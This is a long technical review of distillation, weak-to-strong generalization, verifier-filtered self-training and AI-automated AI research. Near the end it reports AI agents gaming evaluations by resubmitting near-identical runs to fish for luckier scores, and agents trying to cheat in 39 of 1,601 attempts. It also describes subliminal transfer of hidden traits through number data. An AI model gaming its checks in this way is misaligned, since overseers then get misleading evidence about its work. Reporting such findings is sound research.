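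Park, Bae and colleagues (2026) point out in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* that a student that perfectly matches a weaker teacher's probabilities performs no better than the teacher. To outperform it, the student has to match something else or stop training early.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, gave the student a different target. They started with a model of 4 billion weights (4B) and an expert version of it that had gone through reinforcement learning on maths or programming problems. The target for their 8B student adds the difference between those two small models to the student's own original scores:

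$$z_{\text{target}} = z_{\text{8B}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{4B expert}} - z_{\text{4B}})$$

Here $z$ stands for the scores, called logits, that a network converts into probabilities, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. Adding logits multiplies odds, so with $\alpha = 1$ the target multiplies the 8B student's original odds by the factor by which reinforcement learning changed the 4B model's odds. Suppose that the 4B model originally gave even odds to a right and a wrong next step, and that reinforcement learning raised them to 3 to 1. If the 8B student started at 2 to 1, its target is 6 to 1, and the right step's probability rises from 67% to 86%.

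The table gives average accuracy on four maths competitions and three programming benchmarks.

| Model | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 4B model | 14.9% | 54.8% |
| 4B expert | 48.8% | 61.5% |
| 8B student before training | 17.0% | 57.6% |
| 8B student, ordinary on-policy distillation | 46.5% | 58.7% |
| 8B student, trained on the combined target | 51.8% | 60.9% |

The student surpassed the expert in maths but stayed slightly below it in programming. The maths result does not strictly show a student beating its teacher, because the student's training target included its own earlier version. The expert's skill also came from problems with known answers, so information from outside the models had entered the process before distillation began.

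In a second experiment, Yu and colleagues improved the student without an expert, using only two models weaker than the student. They took the difference between the scores of the ordinary 4B model and a 0.6B one, and added it to the student's scores. The student's average result rose from 17.0% to 23.0% in maths and from 57.6% to 58.8% in programming. Nearly half of the maths gain came from one of the four competitions.

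Park and colleagues instead use the weak teacher to speed up learning. A program checks the student's answers, and the checks determine how training changes the student. The method uses the teacher only to strengthen the part of each change that lies along the direction in which reinforcement learning had moved the teacher. Students reached their teachers' level with 33–67% fewer updates than students that learned from the checks alone, then went past it by learning from the checks.

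A student can also beat its teacher on one test and lose on most others. In *Ask to Distill*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write practice questions for on-policy distillation. The model earned a high score for a question if the student and teacher differed on the answer's wording but the teacher still favoured tokens that were plausible to the student. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, one 4B student trained on these questions scored 35.9% against its teacher's 33.7%, a difference of seven or eight problems out of 342. The student scored below its teacher on all five other programming benchmarks, averaging 39.6% against 41.8%.

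Sun and colleagues report 39 comparisons between a student and its teacher in maths, programming and tasks that involve using software tools. The student was ahead in nine, seven of them in maths. The student did not have the higher average in any of the seven student–teacher pairs. With this many comparisons, even a student that is slightly worse overall would be expected to win a few.

A student much smaller than its teacher usually performs far worse. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training*, distilled a 70B model into an 8B one using 939,000 instructions and responses. The student averaged 51.5% on five benchmarks and the teacher 66.4%. Fine-tuning the student directly on the same responses gave 51.6%, so distillation gave no benefit. With only 10,000 examples, distillation was up to five percentage points better than direct fine-tuning.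 Even with the full dataset, the student improved by about four points when its teacher had also been trained on other data.

### Which mistakes a student leaves behind

Averaging removes a teacher's random errors but keeps its systematic ones. A language model's errors need not be strictly random, since it may give the same answer every time it receives the same example. Whether averaging removes them depends on whether they follow a pattern that the student learns.

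In the earlier example of film reviews, a student that judges by general tone can't reproduce mistakes scattered among similar reviews, but it can easily learn to misread every sarcastic one. Burns and colleagues found support for this in early experiments with artificial errors, where the student improved more on its teacher when the errors were harder to imitate.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, make the idea precise. They show that the student's gain over the teacher is approximately equal to its misfit, which measures how far its answers differ from the teacher's. Geometry explains why. Picture all the rules that the student can represent as a flat surface, and suppose that the correct rule lies on it while the teacher's rule lies somewhere above. Training finds the point on the surface closest to the teacher. That point,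 the teacher and the correct rule form a right triangle, so by Pythagoras's theorem

$$\text{teacher's error}^2 = \text{student's error}^2 + \text{misfit}^2.$$

If the teacher's squared error is 25 and the squared misfit is 16, the student's squared error is 9. The networks that learned from a crude smoke solver also benefited from a mismatch between their structure and the solver's errors.

The result depends on the student being able to represent the correct rule. Otherwise, the student may disagree with the teacher because it can't represent something the teacher got right, so disagreement alone is a poor sign of improvement.

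### Signal and noise in a student with too few labels

A student with too few labels can fail to copy its teacher even when it can represent exactly the same rules. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies this in linear regression, where a rule is a list of $p$ weights, one for each input feature. The teacher learns from noisy data and then labels $m$ new examples for the student. Training gives each model the smallest weights that fit its data perfectly.

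If $m$ is less than $p$, the student's labels can't determine all the weights. The student keeps the part of the teacher's rule that lies in $m$ directions and sets the rest to zero. Each direction is a mixture of features that depends on which examples the student received.

Take the simplest case, in which all the directions matter equally and the teacher's errors are unrelated to the correct rule. Call the average squared size of the correct answers the signal, and the teacher's average squared error the noise. The student loses the signal in the directions it drops and copies the noise in those it keeps:

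$$\text{student's error} = \left(1 - \frac{m}{p}\right) \times \text{signal} + \frac{m}{p} \times \text{noise}$$

The teacher's error is just the noise. Subtracting it gives

$$\text{student's error} - \text{teacher's error} = \left(1 - \frac{m}{p}\right)(\text{signal} - \text{noise}).$$

The student therefore beats the teacher only if the noise exceeds the signal. For example, with a signal of 100, a noise of 40 and half of the directions kept, the student's error is 50 + 20 = 70, compared with 40 for the teacher. With a noise of 150, the student's error is 125, compared with 150 for the teacher. But answering zero to every question would give an error of only 100, so this improvement has no practical value. Zeinalpour and Najafi write that equal directions can't produce a gain in their setting unless training also penalizes large weights. A very noisy teacher is an exception in principle,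 but hardly anyone would want to use one.

Real data is less even. House prices, for instance, may depend mostly on size and location and only slightly on dozens of other features. Zeinalpour and Najafi prove that if the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the student keeps, on average, at least as large a share of the high-variance directions as of the low-variance ones, though the shares still add up to $m$. This helps if the signal is concentrated in the high-variance directions and the noise is spread more evenly.

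A simplified example with two directions shows how much difference this makes. The strong direction has a signal of 100 and the weak one a signal of 1. The teacher has a noise of 10 in each, so its total error is 20. The table applies the same formula to each direction separately and adds the results. The shares are illustrative.

| Teacher labels | Share of strong direction kept | Share of weak direction kept | Student's error |
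|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 60% | 5% | 47.5 |
| More | 95% | 20% | 17.3 |
| Many | 99.9% | 90% | 19.2 |
| Enough to copy the teacher | 100% | 100% | 20.0 |

In the second row, the student beats the teacher even though the total signal is five times the noise. It keeps nearly all of the teacher's rule in the strong direction and drops most of it in the weak direction, where the rule was mainly noise. A student trained on few labels loses too much of the signal, while one trained on many reproduces the teacher's noise as well.

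### When more labels remove the advantage

Zeinalpour and Najafi checked their theory in simulations with 400 features and a teacher trained on 200 examples. In one setting, the student did worse than the teacher until it had about 17 labels. It did better with more, but its advantage shrank toward zero as the number of labels approached 400. With 400 or more, it copied the teacher exactly. When the strength of the directions fell off more steeply, the student needed about 38 labels to match the teacher. In a noisier version of that setting, it beat the teacher with one or two labels, did worse with somewhat more, and beat it again above about 29.

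A second round of fitting helped the student in these simulations by filtering out some of the noise that the teacher had absorbed. The student had no advantage over the teacher in size or training method. Better training might have removed some of that noise from the teacher itself. Earlier theoretical work that Zeinalpour and Najafi discuss finds that a student can make up for a teacher's lack of a suitable penalty on large weights.

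They also analyse a student that has more features than its teacher. If labels are scarcer than the student's features, only a limited range of label counts is useful, again, and going beyond it can leave the student worse than the teacher. If features are scarcer, the number of labels only has to be large enough, and adding more does no harm.

Zeinalpour and Najafi cite evidence from language models in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), a large set of distillation experiments by researchers at Apple and the University of Oxford. They say the paper found that adding teacher labels eventually eliminates the student's advantage over its teacher, even when the student is much larger. The paper's results support this. Busbridge and colleagues trained students on 8 to 512 billion tokens, using the teacher's full probabilities for each next token. Some students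 larger than their teachers came to predict real text better than the teachers did, but with enough further training, their error rose until it matched the teacher's.

Busbridge and colleagues say the student returns to the teacher's level because a larger student can represent whatever the teacher does and, once it has seen enough of the teacher's output, matches the teacher everywhere. But they say this does not explain why the student was ahead before that. The bottleneck in the linear theory is one possible reason, but their experiments don't test it.

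Another possible explanation is that the student outperformed its teacher because it hadn't finished learning, since more tokens also meant more training steps in these experiments. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a linear student that learns in small steps. This student picks up strong directions quickly and weak ones slowly, so it can learn most of the signal while leaving out much of the noise from the teacher's own training. This would also fit Burns and colleagues' finding that accuracy rose and then fell within a single pass through the data. Separating the two explanations would require varying the number of different examples while keeping the number of training steps fixed.

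Busbridge and colleagues also found that, with enough data and computation, distillation never produced a better model than training directly on real text. If developers need only one student and would also have to train the teacher, they get a better model by using the whole budget to train the student directly. Distillation is worthwhile when the teacher already exists or has other uses, and the student's training budget is modest.

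### Knowledge and capacity that the teacher lacks

The linear student has no prior training, but GPT-4 had already learned from a vast amount of human text before Burns and colleagues trained it on weak labels. That text contains many examples of people doing the experiment's tasks well, so the labels may have done little more than indicate which task to perform. Burns and colleagues warn that this could make their results look too good, since people have not written examples of the superhuman work that future systems might do. In a test on seven of the language tasks, the largest models did about as well with five correct examples in the prompt as after fine-tuning on many, which suggests that they already had much of the necessary ability before fine-tuning.

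Pretraining is a form of grounding here because it gave the student information from outside the teacher. The student learned this information before it saw the teacher's labels, and used it to correct them.

Greater capacity can also help a student outperform its teacher. Zeinalpour and Najafi show that in the linear model where student and teacher have different features, the student must have more features than the teacher to outperform it, though this alone is not enough. Busbridge and colleagues likewise saw students outperform their teachers only when the students were larger.

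A difference in capacity can also make a better teacher less useful. Sun and colleagues trained the same 4B student once with a 4B teacher that averaged 41.8% on the programming benchmarks and once with a 30B teacher that averaged 50.0%. The student reached 39.6% with the weaker teacher but only 35.7% with the stronger one. Busbridge and colleagues also found that improving the teacher beyond a certain point made the student worse. They attributed this to a gap in learning ability between teacher and student, of which size is only one part.

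### Voting among chess players

A student with many teachers can combine their judgments. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on text records of chess games from a website where people of all levels play. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The models were not shown the board or the players' ratings, and learned only to predict the next character of the game.

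The first two models reached ratings of around 1500, far above the rating of any player whose games they learned from. They did so only at a very low temperature, which makes a model choose its most probable move almost every time.

Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position, while the rest divide evenly among six worse ones. A model that imitates them faithfully plays the best move 40% of the time, so it is as good as the average player. If the model instead always chooses the most probable move, it plays the best move every time, as if the players had voted. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their idealized setting, a model can sometimes beat the best player in the data by choosing the most probable move, but never by imitating faithfully. Even one player's games could be enough if that player's mistakes were random.

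Voting fails if many of the players make the same mistake. If half of them take a pawn that turns out to be a trap and only 40% find the best move, the model will take the pawn every time.

The third model did not surpass the 1500-rated players it learned from. The chess researchers attribute this to a lack of variety in its training data, and find more generally that the method needs players with different weaknesses. Another possibility is that a network of this size, playing without a board, can't get much beyond 1500 with this kind of training.

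Low temperature improves chess play by removing less common moves, many of which are mistakes. But a story or a set of weather forecasts needs some of its less common possibilities. When models train repeatedly on their predecessors' text, low temperature removes such possibilities and makes accuracy decline faster.

### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

Students can also pick up a teacher's traits when nobody can see those traits in the training data. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment under many conditions in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026).

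The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves a certain animal, such as cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They keep only the outputs that consist entirely of correctly formatted numbers. They then train a student on 10,000 of these outputs, without the instruction about the animal. When asked questions such as what its favourite animal is, the student in some cases chooses the teacher's animal much more often than it did before training.

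Cloud and colleagues found that teacher and student must start from the same model for the effect to occur. One proposed explanation is that a network's weights link unrelated tokens, so making one more likely also changes the probability of others. If a preference for wolves makes certain digits slightly more likely in the teacher, then training an identical model on those digits can also strengthen its preference for wolves. In a different model, the same digits may have no connection with wolves. Later work traced the signal to digits that the student would not have predicted itself, and leaving those digits out of training removed the effect.

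Most weak-to-strong pairs differ in size, so they can't share a complete set of starting weights. Sharing a complete set is easier when a company distils one version of a model into another of the same size.

Nief and colleagues show that the effect is also fragile. They used LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that freezes a model's original weights and learns a compact correction to them. A setting called the rank limits how many independent directions the correction can have. The table shows how often a Qwen model with 7 billion weights mentioned wolves after training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves. Before training, the rate was 8.9%.

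| LoRA rank | 2 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that mention wolves | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 10.3% |

The preference was strongest at a middle rank and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. The best rank differed between animals, and a preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank. A Llama model showed no effect.

Like the linear student with a limited number of labels, these students worked under a restriction that was most effective at an intermediate level. Restricting what a student can learn doesn't necessarily favour what is true or useful. The restriction filtered out noise in the linear case, but here it apparently led the student to reproduce the teacher's digits through a change that also affected its animal preferences.

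The paper's title calls subliminal learning an artifact of LoRA, which may go too far. Cloud and colleagues reliably found it in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's own service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service works, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the same explanation applies.

The preference also depended heavily on the system prompt, the introductory text that tells a model what it is. When Nief and colleagues trained the Qwen model at rank 8 with a prompt that called it ChatGPT, it mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt but in 0.9% under its usual Qwen prompt. A developer who tested the student only with the usual prompt would have missed the preference.

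## Self-generated training data checked by tests, proofs and experiments

In the weak-to-strong experiments, the student's pretraining corrected some of its teacher's mistakes. A model that trains on its own answers needs another source of correction, and without one, the language models in the collapse experiments got worse. A checker can correct the model by filtering its answers. The model proposes many answers, and the next model trains on those that pass. The checker might run a program on a set of tests, or put a proposed solution to an algebra problem back into the equation. Whether an answer passes depends on whether it is right, so the results add information that the model's output doesn't contain, as observations do in weather forecasting.

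*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an early version from 2022, called STaR. A language model wrote out its reasoning for each problem, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the reasoning that led to the correct final answer. Because only the final answer is checked, faulty reasoning that happens to reach the correct answer also passes.

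### What a filter does to the data

Suppose a model answers 2,000 questions and gets 30% of them right, and a checker accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. It accepts 570 of the 600 right answers and 140 of the 1,400 wrong ones. Of the 710 answers that remain, 80% are right. If $p$ is the share of right answers before filtering and $p'$ the share afterwards, then

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{a}{f} \times \frac{p}{1-p},$$

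where $a$ is the share of right answers that the checker accepts and $f$ the share of wrong ones. Here $a/f$ is 9.5, so the odds rise from 3 to 7 to about 4 to 1. If the next model is only as accurate as this data, a second round raises the share to 97%.

The ratio $a/f$ has some of the same effect as $K$, the weight of the observations in data assimilation. A checker that accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a ratio of 1, so it discards data without improving what remains. An observation can pull a wrong estimate toward the truth, but a checker can only reject a wrong answer. If the model never produces the right answer to a question, filtering cannot add that answer to the training data.

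The overall figure of 80% can also hide a serious problem. Suppose the checker is the same as before, half of the questions are easy, and the model gets 58% of those right but only 2% of the others.

| Questions | Right before filtering | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 58% | 551 | 42 | 93% |
| Hard half | 2% | 19 | 98 | 16% |
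| All | 30% | 570 | 140 | 80% |

Most of the accepted answers to hard questions are wrong, because the model produced so many wrong ones. For 80% of the accepted answers in the hard half to be right, the checker would have to pass no more than about one wrong answer in 200. Harder questions therefore require a more accurate checker.

So far, the checker's mistakes have been random. Suppose instead that the model and the checker share one mistake, such as treating every year divisible by four as a leap year, which is wrong for 1900. This mistake makes the model get 140 questions wrong, and the checker accepts all 140 answers while rejecting every other wrong one. The data is still 80% right. But the next model inherits this bias by learning the false rule, and the checker accepts it again, so accuracy can never rise above 93%, however many rounds follow.

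Training can also exploit an imperfect check by producing answers that pass without being right, much as squared error rewards blurred forecasts.

### AlphaZero and the rules of the game

*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned the three games from their rules alone. Its network started with random weights and never trained on a human game. For any position, the network estimated who would win and how promising each move was. Before each move, the program used these estimates to explore 800 continuations, and this search usually found a better move than the one the network had rated most promising.

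The program played against itself and trained the network to reduce

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a,$$

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here $z$ is the result of the game and $v$ the network's prediction of it. For each move $a$, $p_a$ is the probability the network gave it and $\pi_a$ the share of the search devoted to it.

The second term trains the network to reach the search's conclusions without searching. Like a rollout of DLESyM, the search works out consequences of what the network has already learned. The first term corrects the network using the results of games, which are determined by the rules. If the network rates a position as winning but games from it keep ending in defeat, training lowers the rating. One game is weak evidence about any one move, because players can win despite mistakes, but the chess version trained on 44 million games. It then played 1,000 games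 against Stockfish, a leading chess program, winning 155 and losing 6.

The rules of chess define the game, so a program that applies them correctly simulates it without error. A weather simulator's equations only approximate the atmosphere. A network trained against SPEEDY in this way would become very good at predicting SPEEDY's simulated world, in which the mountains are too smooth.

### Computer-checked mathematics

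Mathematics has a check almost as good as the rules of chess. In a proof language such as Lean, a mathematician or a model writes every step of a proof in a form that a small program can verify. The program accepts a proof only if each step follows from the previous ones, so $f$ is practically zero. A model that finds a proof once in 1,000 attempts can therefore still produce clean training data, as long as its developers have enough computing power to run that many attempts.

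*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that applied AlphaZero's approach to Lean. AlphaProof trained on millions of problems that a language model had translated from ordinary mathematical writing. Even a bad translation usually produced a mathematical statement that AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove, which limited the harm from translation errors. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

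This kind of check also works on results that few people could grade. If a model proves a theorem that mathematicians have been unable to prove, it had no human proof to imitate, but a computer can still check every step. Among current uses of AI, proof checking is probably the clearest example of a check that keeps working as models become more capable than the people who train them.

Lean can't check whether a theorem is interesting, or whether its formal statement matches what a mathematician meant. A model trained only on proofs would get no correction on either.

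### Verified data in language models

Checks for most language-model tasks are much less reliable. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) asked when an imperfect check is enough. They worked out conditions in a simple mathematical model of classification, then tested the idea on networks that compute a property of matrices and on language models that summarize news. Performance on both tasks fell when the models were trained on unfiltered generated data. Selecting the data with a verifier could prevent the decline, even when the verifier made mistakes.

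Simple arithmetic suggests why the filter needn't be perfect. If a question has two possible answers and the errors are random, a student with enough examples learns whichever answer is more common. The filter only has to put right answers in the majority, which happens when $a/f$ is greater than the original odds against a right answer. For a model that is right 30% of the time, those odds are about 2.33, so a ratio of 2.4 would be enough.

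Luo and colleagues set a higher standard, that each generation should improve on the last. They used five open models of 1.7 to 8 billion weights. In each generation, the current model wrote new questions in mathematics and science, and the researchers selected 500 of them. A stronger outside model, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, checked the answers. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the human-written examples and all the questions selected so far.

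The table shows accuracy after five generations, averaged over the five models and four benchmarks. Self-Instruct is an older method that gives the model a few example questions and asks for more like them. KITE is the method Luo and colleagues propose.

| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original models) | 55.5% |
| Human-written examples | 56.6% |
| Human-written examples and Self-Instruct questions | 55.9% |
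| Human-written examples and KITE questions | 57.4% |

Models trained with Self-Instruct's questions did slightly worse than models trained on human-written examples alone, even though the answers had gone through the same check. The choice of questions apparently matters as well as the accuracy of the answers. A model that chooses its own questions tends to write the kind it already handles well. After training on accumulated synthetic data, one model got better at questions about money, where it was already strong, and worse at algebra and scheduling, where it was weak, which Luo and colleagues call a polarization of competence.

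KITE counters this by estimating which skills the model lacks from its pattern of mistakes and asking for questions that need those skills. The model then answers each candidate question ten times. KITE drops questions where nearly all the answers agree, since the model probably has little to learn from them, and questions where the answers differ most, since these are probably too hard. Without the skill targeting, an 8B Llama model averaged 43.2%, slightly below the 43.5% it scored before any training. With the full method it reached 45.2%.

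The gains are small, and on the hardest science questions they are within the variation between runs. In a separate test of nine generations, accuracy rose on every benchmark in each generation, but by smaller and smaller amounts. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement is distillation from gpt-5-mini, a stronger model that supplied answers. They point out that Self-Instruct used the same outside model and gained much less, which is good evidence that selecting questions helped. But they did not run the loop without gpt-5-mini, so we don't know whether it would still have improved.

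### When a model judges its own answers

Using a model to check itself would remove the need for an outside judge. This might work because checking an answer can be much easier than producing one. Most people need a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 works. Similarly, a model may recognize a mistake that it would often make.

In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Song, Zhang and colleagues had models score their own answers. They measured the generation–verification gap, which is how much accuracy rises when higher-scored answers are given more weight. The gap was 50 percentage points in the example with 2,000 questions, but the checker there had outside information. When models judged themselves, the gap tended to grow with pretraining compute. It was close to zero for factual trivia, where a model that can't name the winner of an election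 can't pick out the right name either. When the researchers repeated the process, accuracy stopped improving after a few rounds and the answers became less varied.

This fits the leap-year example. A model's judgments can bring out information the model has learned but seldom uses, which can be quite useful, but they can't correct an error that also shapes those judgments.

### Testing whether a new training method works

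In recursive self-improvement, an AI system proposes a change to how the next model trains, a computer trains a model with that change, and a benchmark measures the result. The experiment provides the outside information, and the time and computing it needs depend heavily on the task. Timing a piece of code takes seconds. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an AI system that made one calculation used in AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures, run more than 15% faster than the best human versions. Expert engineers judged its strategy similar to that of the best human entries but better executed. The same account describes a deeper advance made by people, a new way of adjusting a network's weights that cut one training run from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes.

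In a harder test, reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The two models each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access, and had to come up with ideas, program them and run the experiments.

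Sol did better, achieving 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. But its method slowed training, and at equal training time its share fell to 15%. It also seems to have combined existing techniques. Fable's method brought no real improvement. Two newer models had probably seen the human paper in training but still fell short of its results, so carrying out a known idea was also difficult. This is a single research problem, and Owen and Bye stress how quickly models are improving.

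Both systems also got around the check by repeating nearly identical training runs when they made little progress, until random variation produced a better score. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Suppose a useless method has a 10% chance of passing a test. If a researcher runs it ten times and reports the best result, that chance rises to 65%. The reported score is then no longer reliable evidence about the method, even though it came from a real experiment.

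### Automated alignment research

AI systems have done much better when the experiments were short and the scoring was hard to manipulate. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems to fix in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and made-up facts. Five agents worked on each problem at once, for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a method, trained the small model for about half an hour on one processor and received a score. The agents could read one another's results.

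Three to five benchmarks measured improvement on each problem. The score was the geometric mean of the improvements, so a method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero. A separate program scored the methods and kept the test questions hidden. Methods that damaged the model's general abilities failed, and the agents were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model.

On all ten problems, the top-scoring method also helped on a further benchmark that the agents didn't know about. Tuning on more than one benchmark seems to have mattered, because methods tuned on only one didn't generalize. About three quarters of the methods trained the small model on text it had generated itself. Unlike in the collapse experiments, an agent chose the text for a purpose and a benchmark tested the result.

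For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research contributed 30 ideas for seven of the problems, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while each agent result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The comparison does show how much an agent can gain from fast feedback. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no difference.

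Chen and colleagues found that the agents also tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a luckier score, as in Epoch's test. None of the 39 became a reported method. The researchers caution that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

Another experiment comes closer to recursive self-improvement. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After training on the best set, which had only about 2,400 examples, the model scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. But Sonnet had chosen its data by its effect on this same audit, so the 65% probably overstates how well the data worked. The audit also covers only the ten problems in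 the study.

### Research that is hard to judge

Many research decisions have no benchmark, so a person or a model has to judge which proposals are worth trying before there are any results.

The filtering formula gives a rough estimate of how much such a judge helps. Suppose 30% of the proposals are good. If a judge accepts 60% of the good proposals and 40% of the bad ones, 39% of those it accepts will be good. A judge that accepts 75% of the good ones and 25% of the bad would raise the share to 56%, and the checker from the first example would raise it to 80%. Measuring how good a judge is would require carrying out the rejected proposals as well.

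*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies of complete projects. In each, agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the central question of an unpublished paper, and that paper's authors graded the result. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders rejected both of the agents' papers. There were only two cases, and the graders already had their own answers in mind, but the result agrees with Anthropic's account in *When AI builds itself* that Claude matches or outperforms skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but remains much weaker at choosing goals.

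### Acceleration at Anthropic

The evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to study how much AI speeds up a whole company, which tests of single tasks can't show. Its staff examined internal data on models, computing and employees, and interviewed about 15 people. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

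The published estimate relies on an index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate of improvement, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 if the index includes other developers' models. METR says this may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

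METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

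That doubling probably required much larger gains in research labour. Cotra, who is at METR but did not work on the assessment, explains the calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better methods. If each contributes one unit a year, doubling the total from two units to four without adding computing power any faster requires better methods to contribute three units instead of one. If methods contributed twice as much as computing to begin with, they need to speed up 2.5 times. Cotra uses a range of two to three times for this speed-up.

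Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, a simple economic model gives

$$\text{rate of new methods} \propto \sqrt{\text{research labour} \times \text{experiment computing}}.$$

If the computing power for experiments stays the same, a rate two to three times as high requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises her estimate to about ten times because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

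### Will the gains continue?

*When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, reports on an expert workshop where participants disagreed about where the growing use of AI in research is leading. Some saw it as a step toward full automation and rapid progress, and others saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

The case for continued gains is that much of AI research can already be checked. Researchers can measure whether code runs faster and whether a training method raises scores on hidden tests. Each experiment adds information that no model had before, so the loop isn't closed as it is when models train on unfiltered text. A better model can also propose better experiments, and Cotra argues that the acceleration could compound quickly. METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent this, although Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D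 Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

The same square-root formula also supports the sceptics. If experiment computing stays fixed, a tenfold increase in labour makes new methods arrive only about three times as fast, and tripling the pace again takes another tenfold increase. Researchers can choose their experiments more carefully, but they can't learn the result of a long training run without doing it or finding a shorter one that predicts it. The index METR used measures well-specified tasks, where checks are best, so a doubling on that index need not mean a doubling on other tasks.

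Each argument seems right about different parts of the work. The evidence for rapid gains is strong where a test takes minutes and is hard to cheat, but weak where the test takes months or people can't agree on what a good result is. It is still unclear how much the second kind of work holds back the first, and the most useful data on this is probably in the redacted evidence.

Safety research may be one of the fields where results take longer to check. Chen and colleagues' agents could try about 150 methods per problem because each took half an hour to train. Some failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days. If testing one method took a week, the same five agents would need 30 weeks to try as many. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, for which feedback is easier to get. They suggest training models to predict which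 experiments will succeed, but those predictions would need to be checked against real results.
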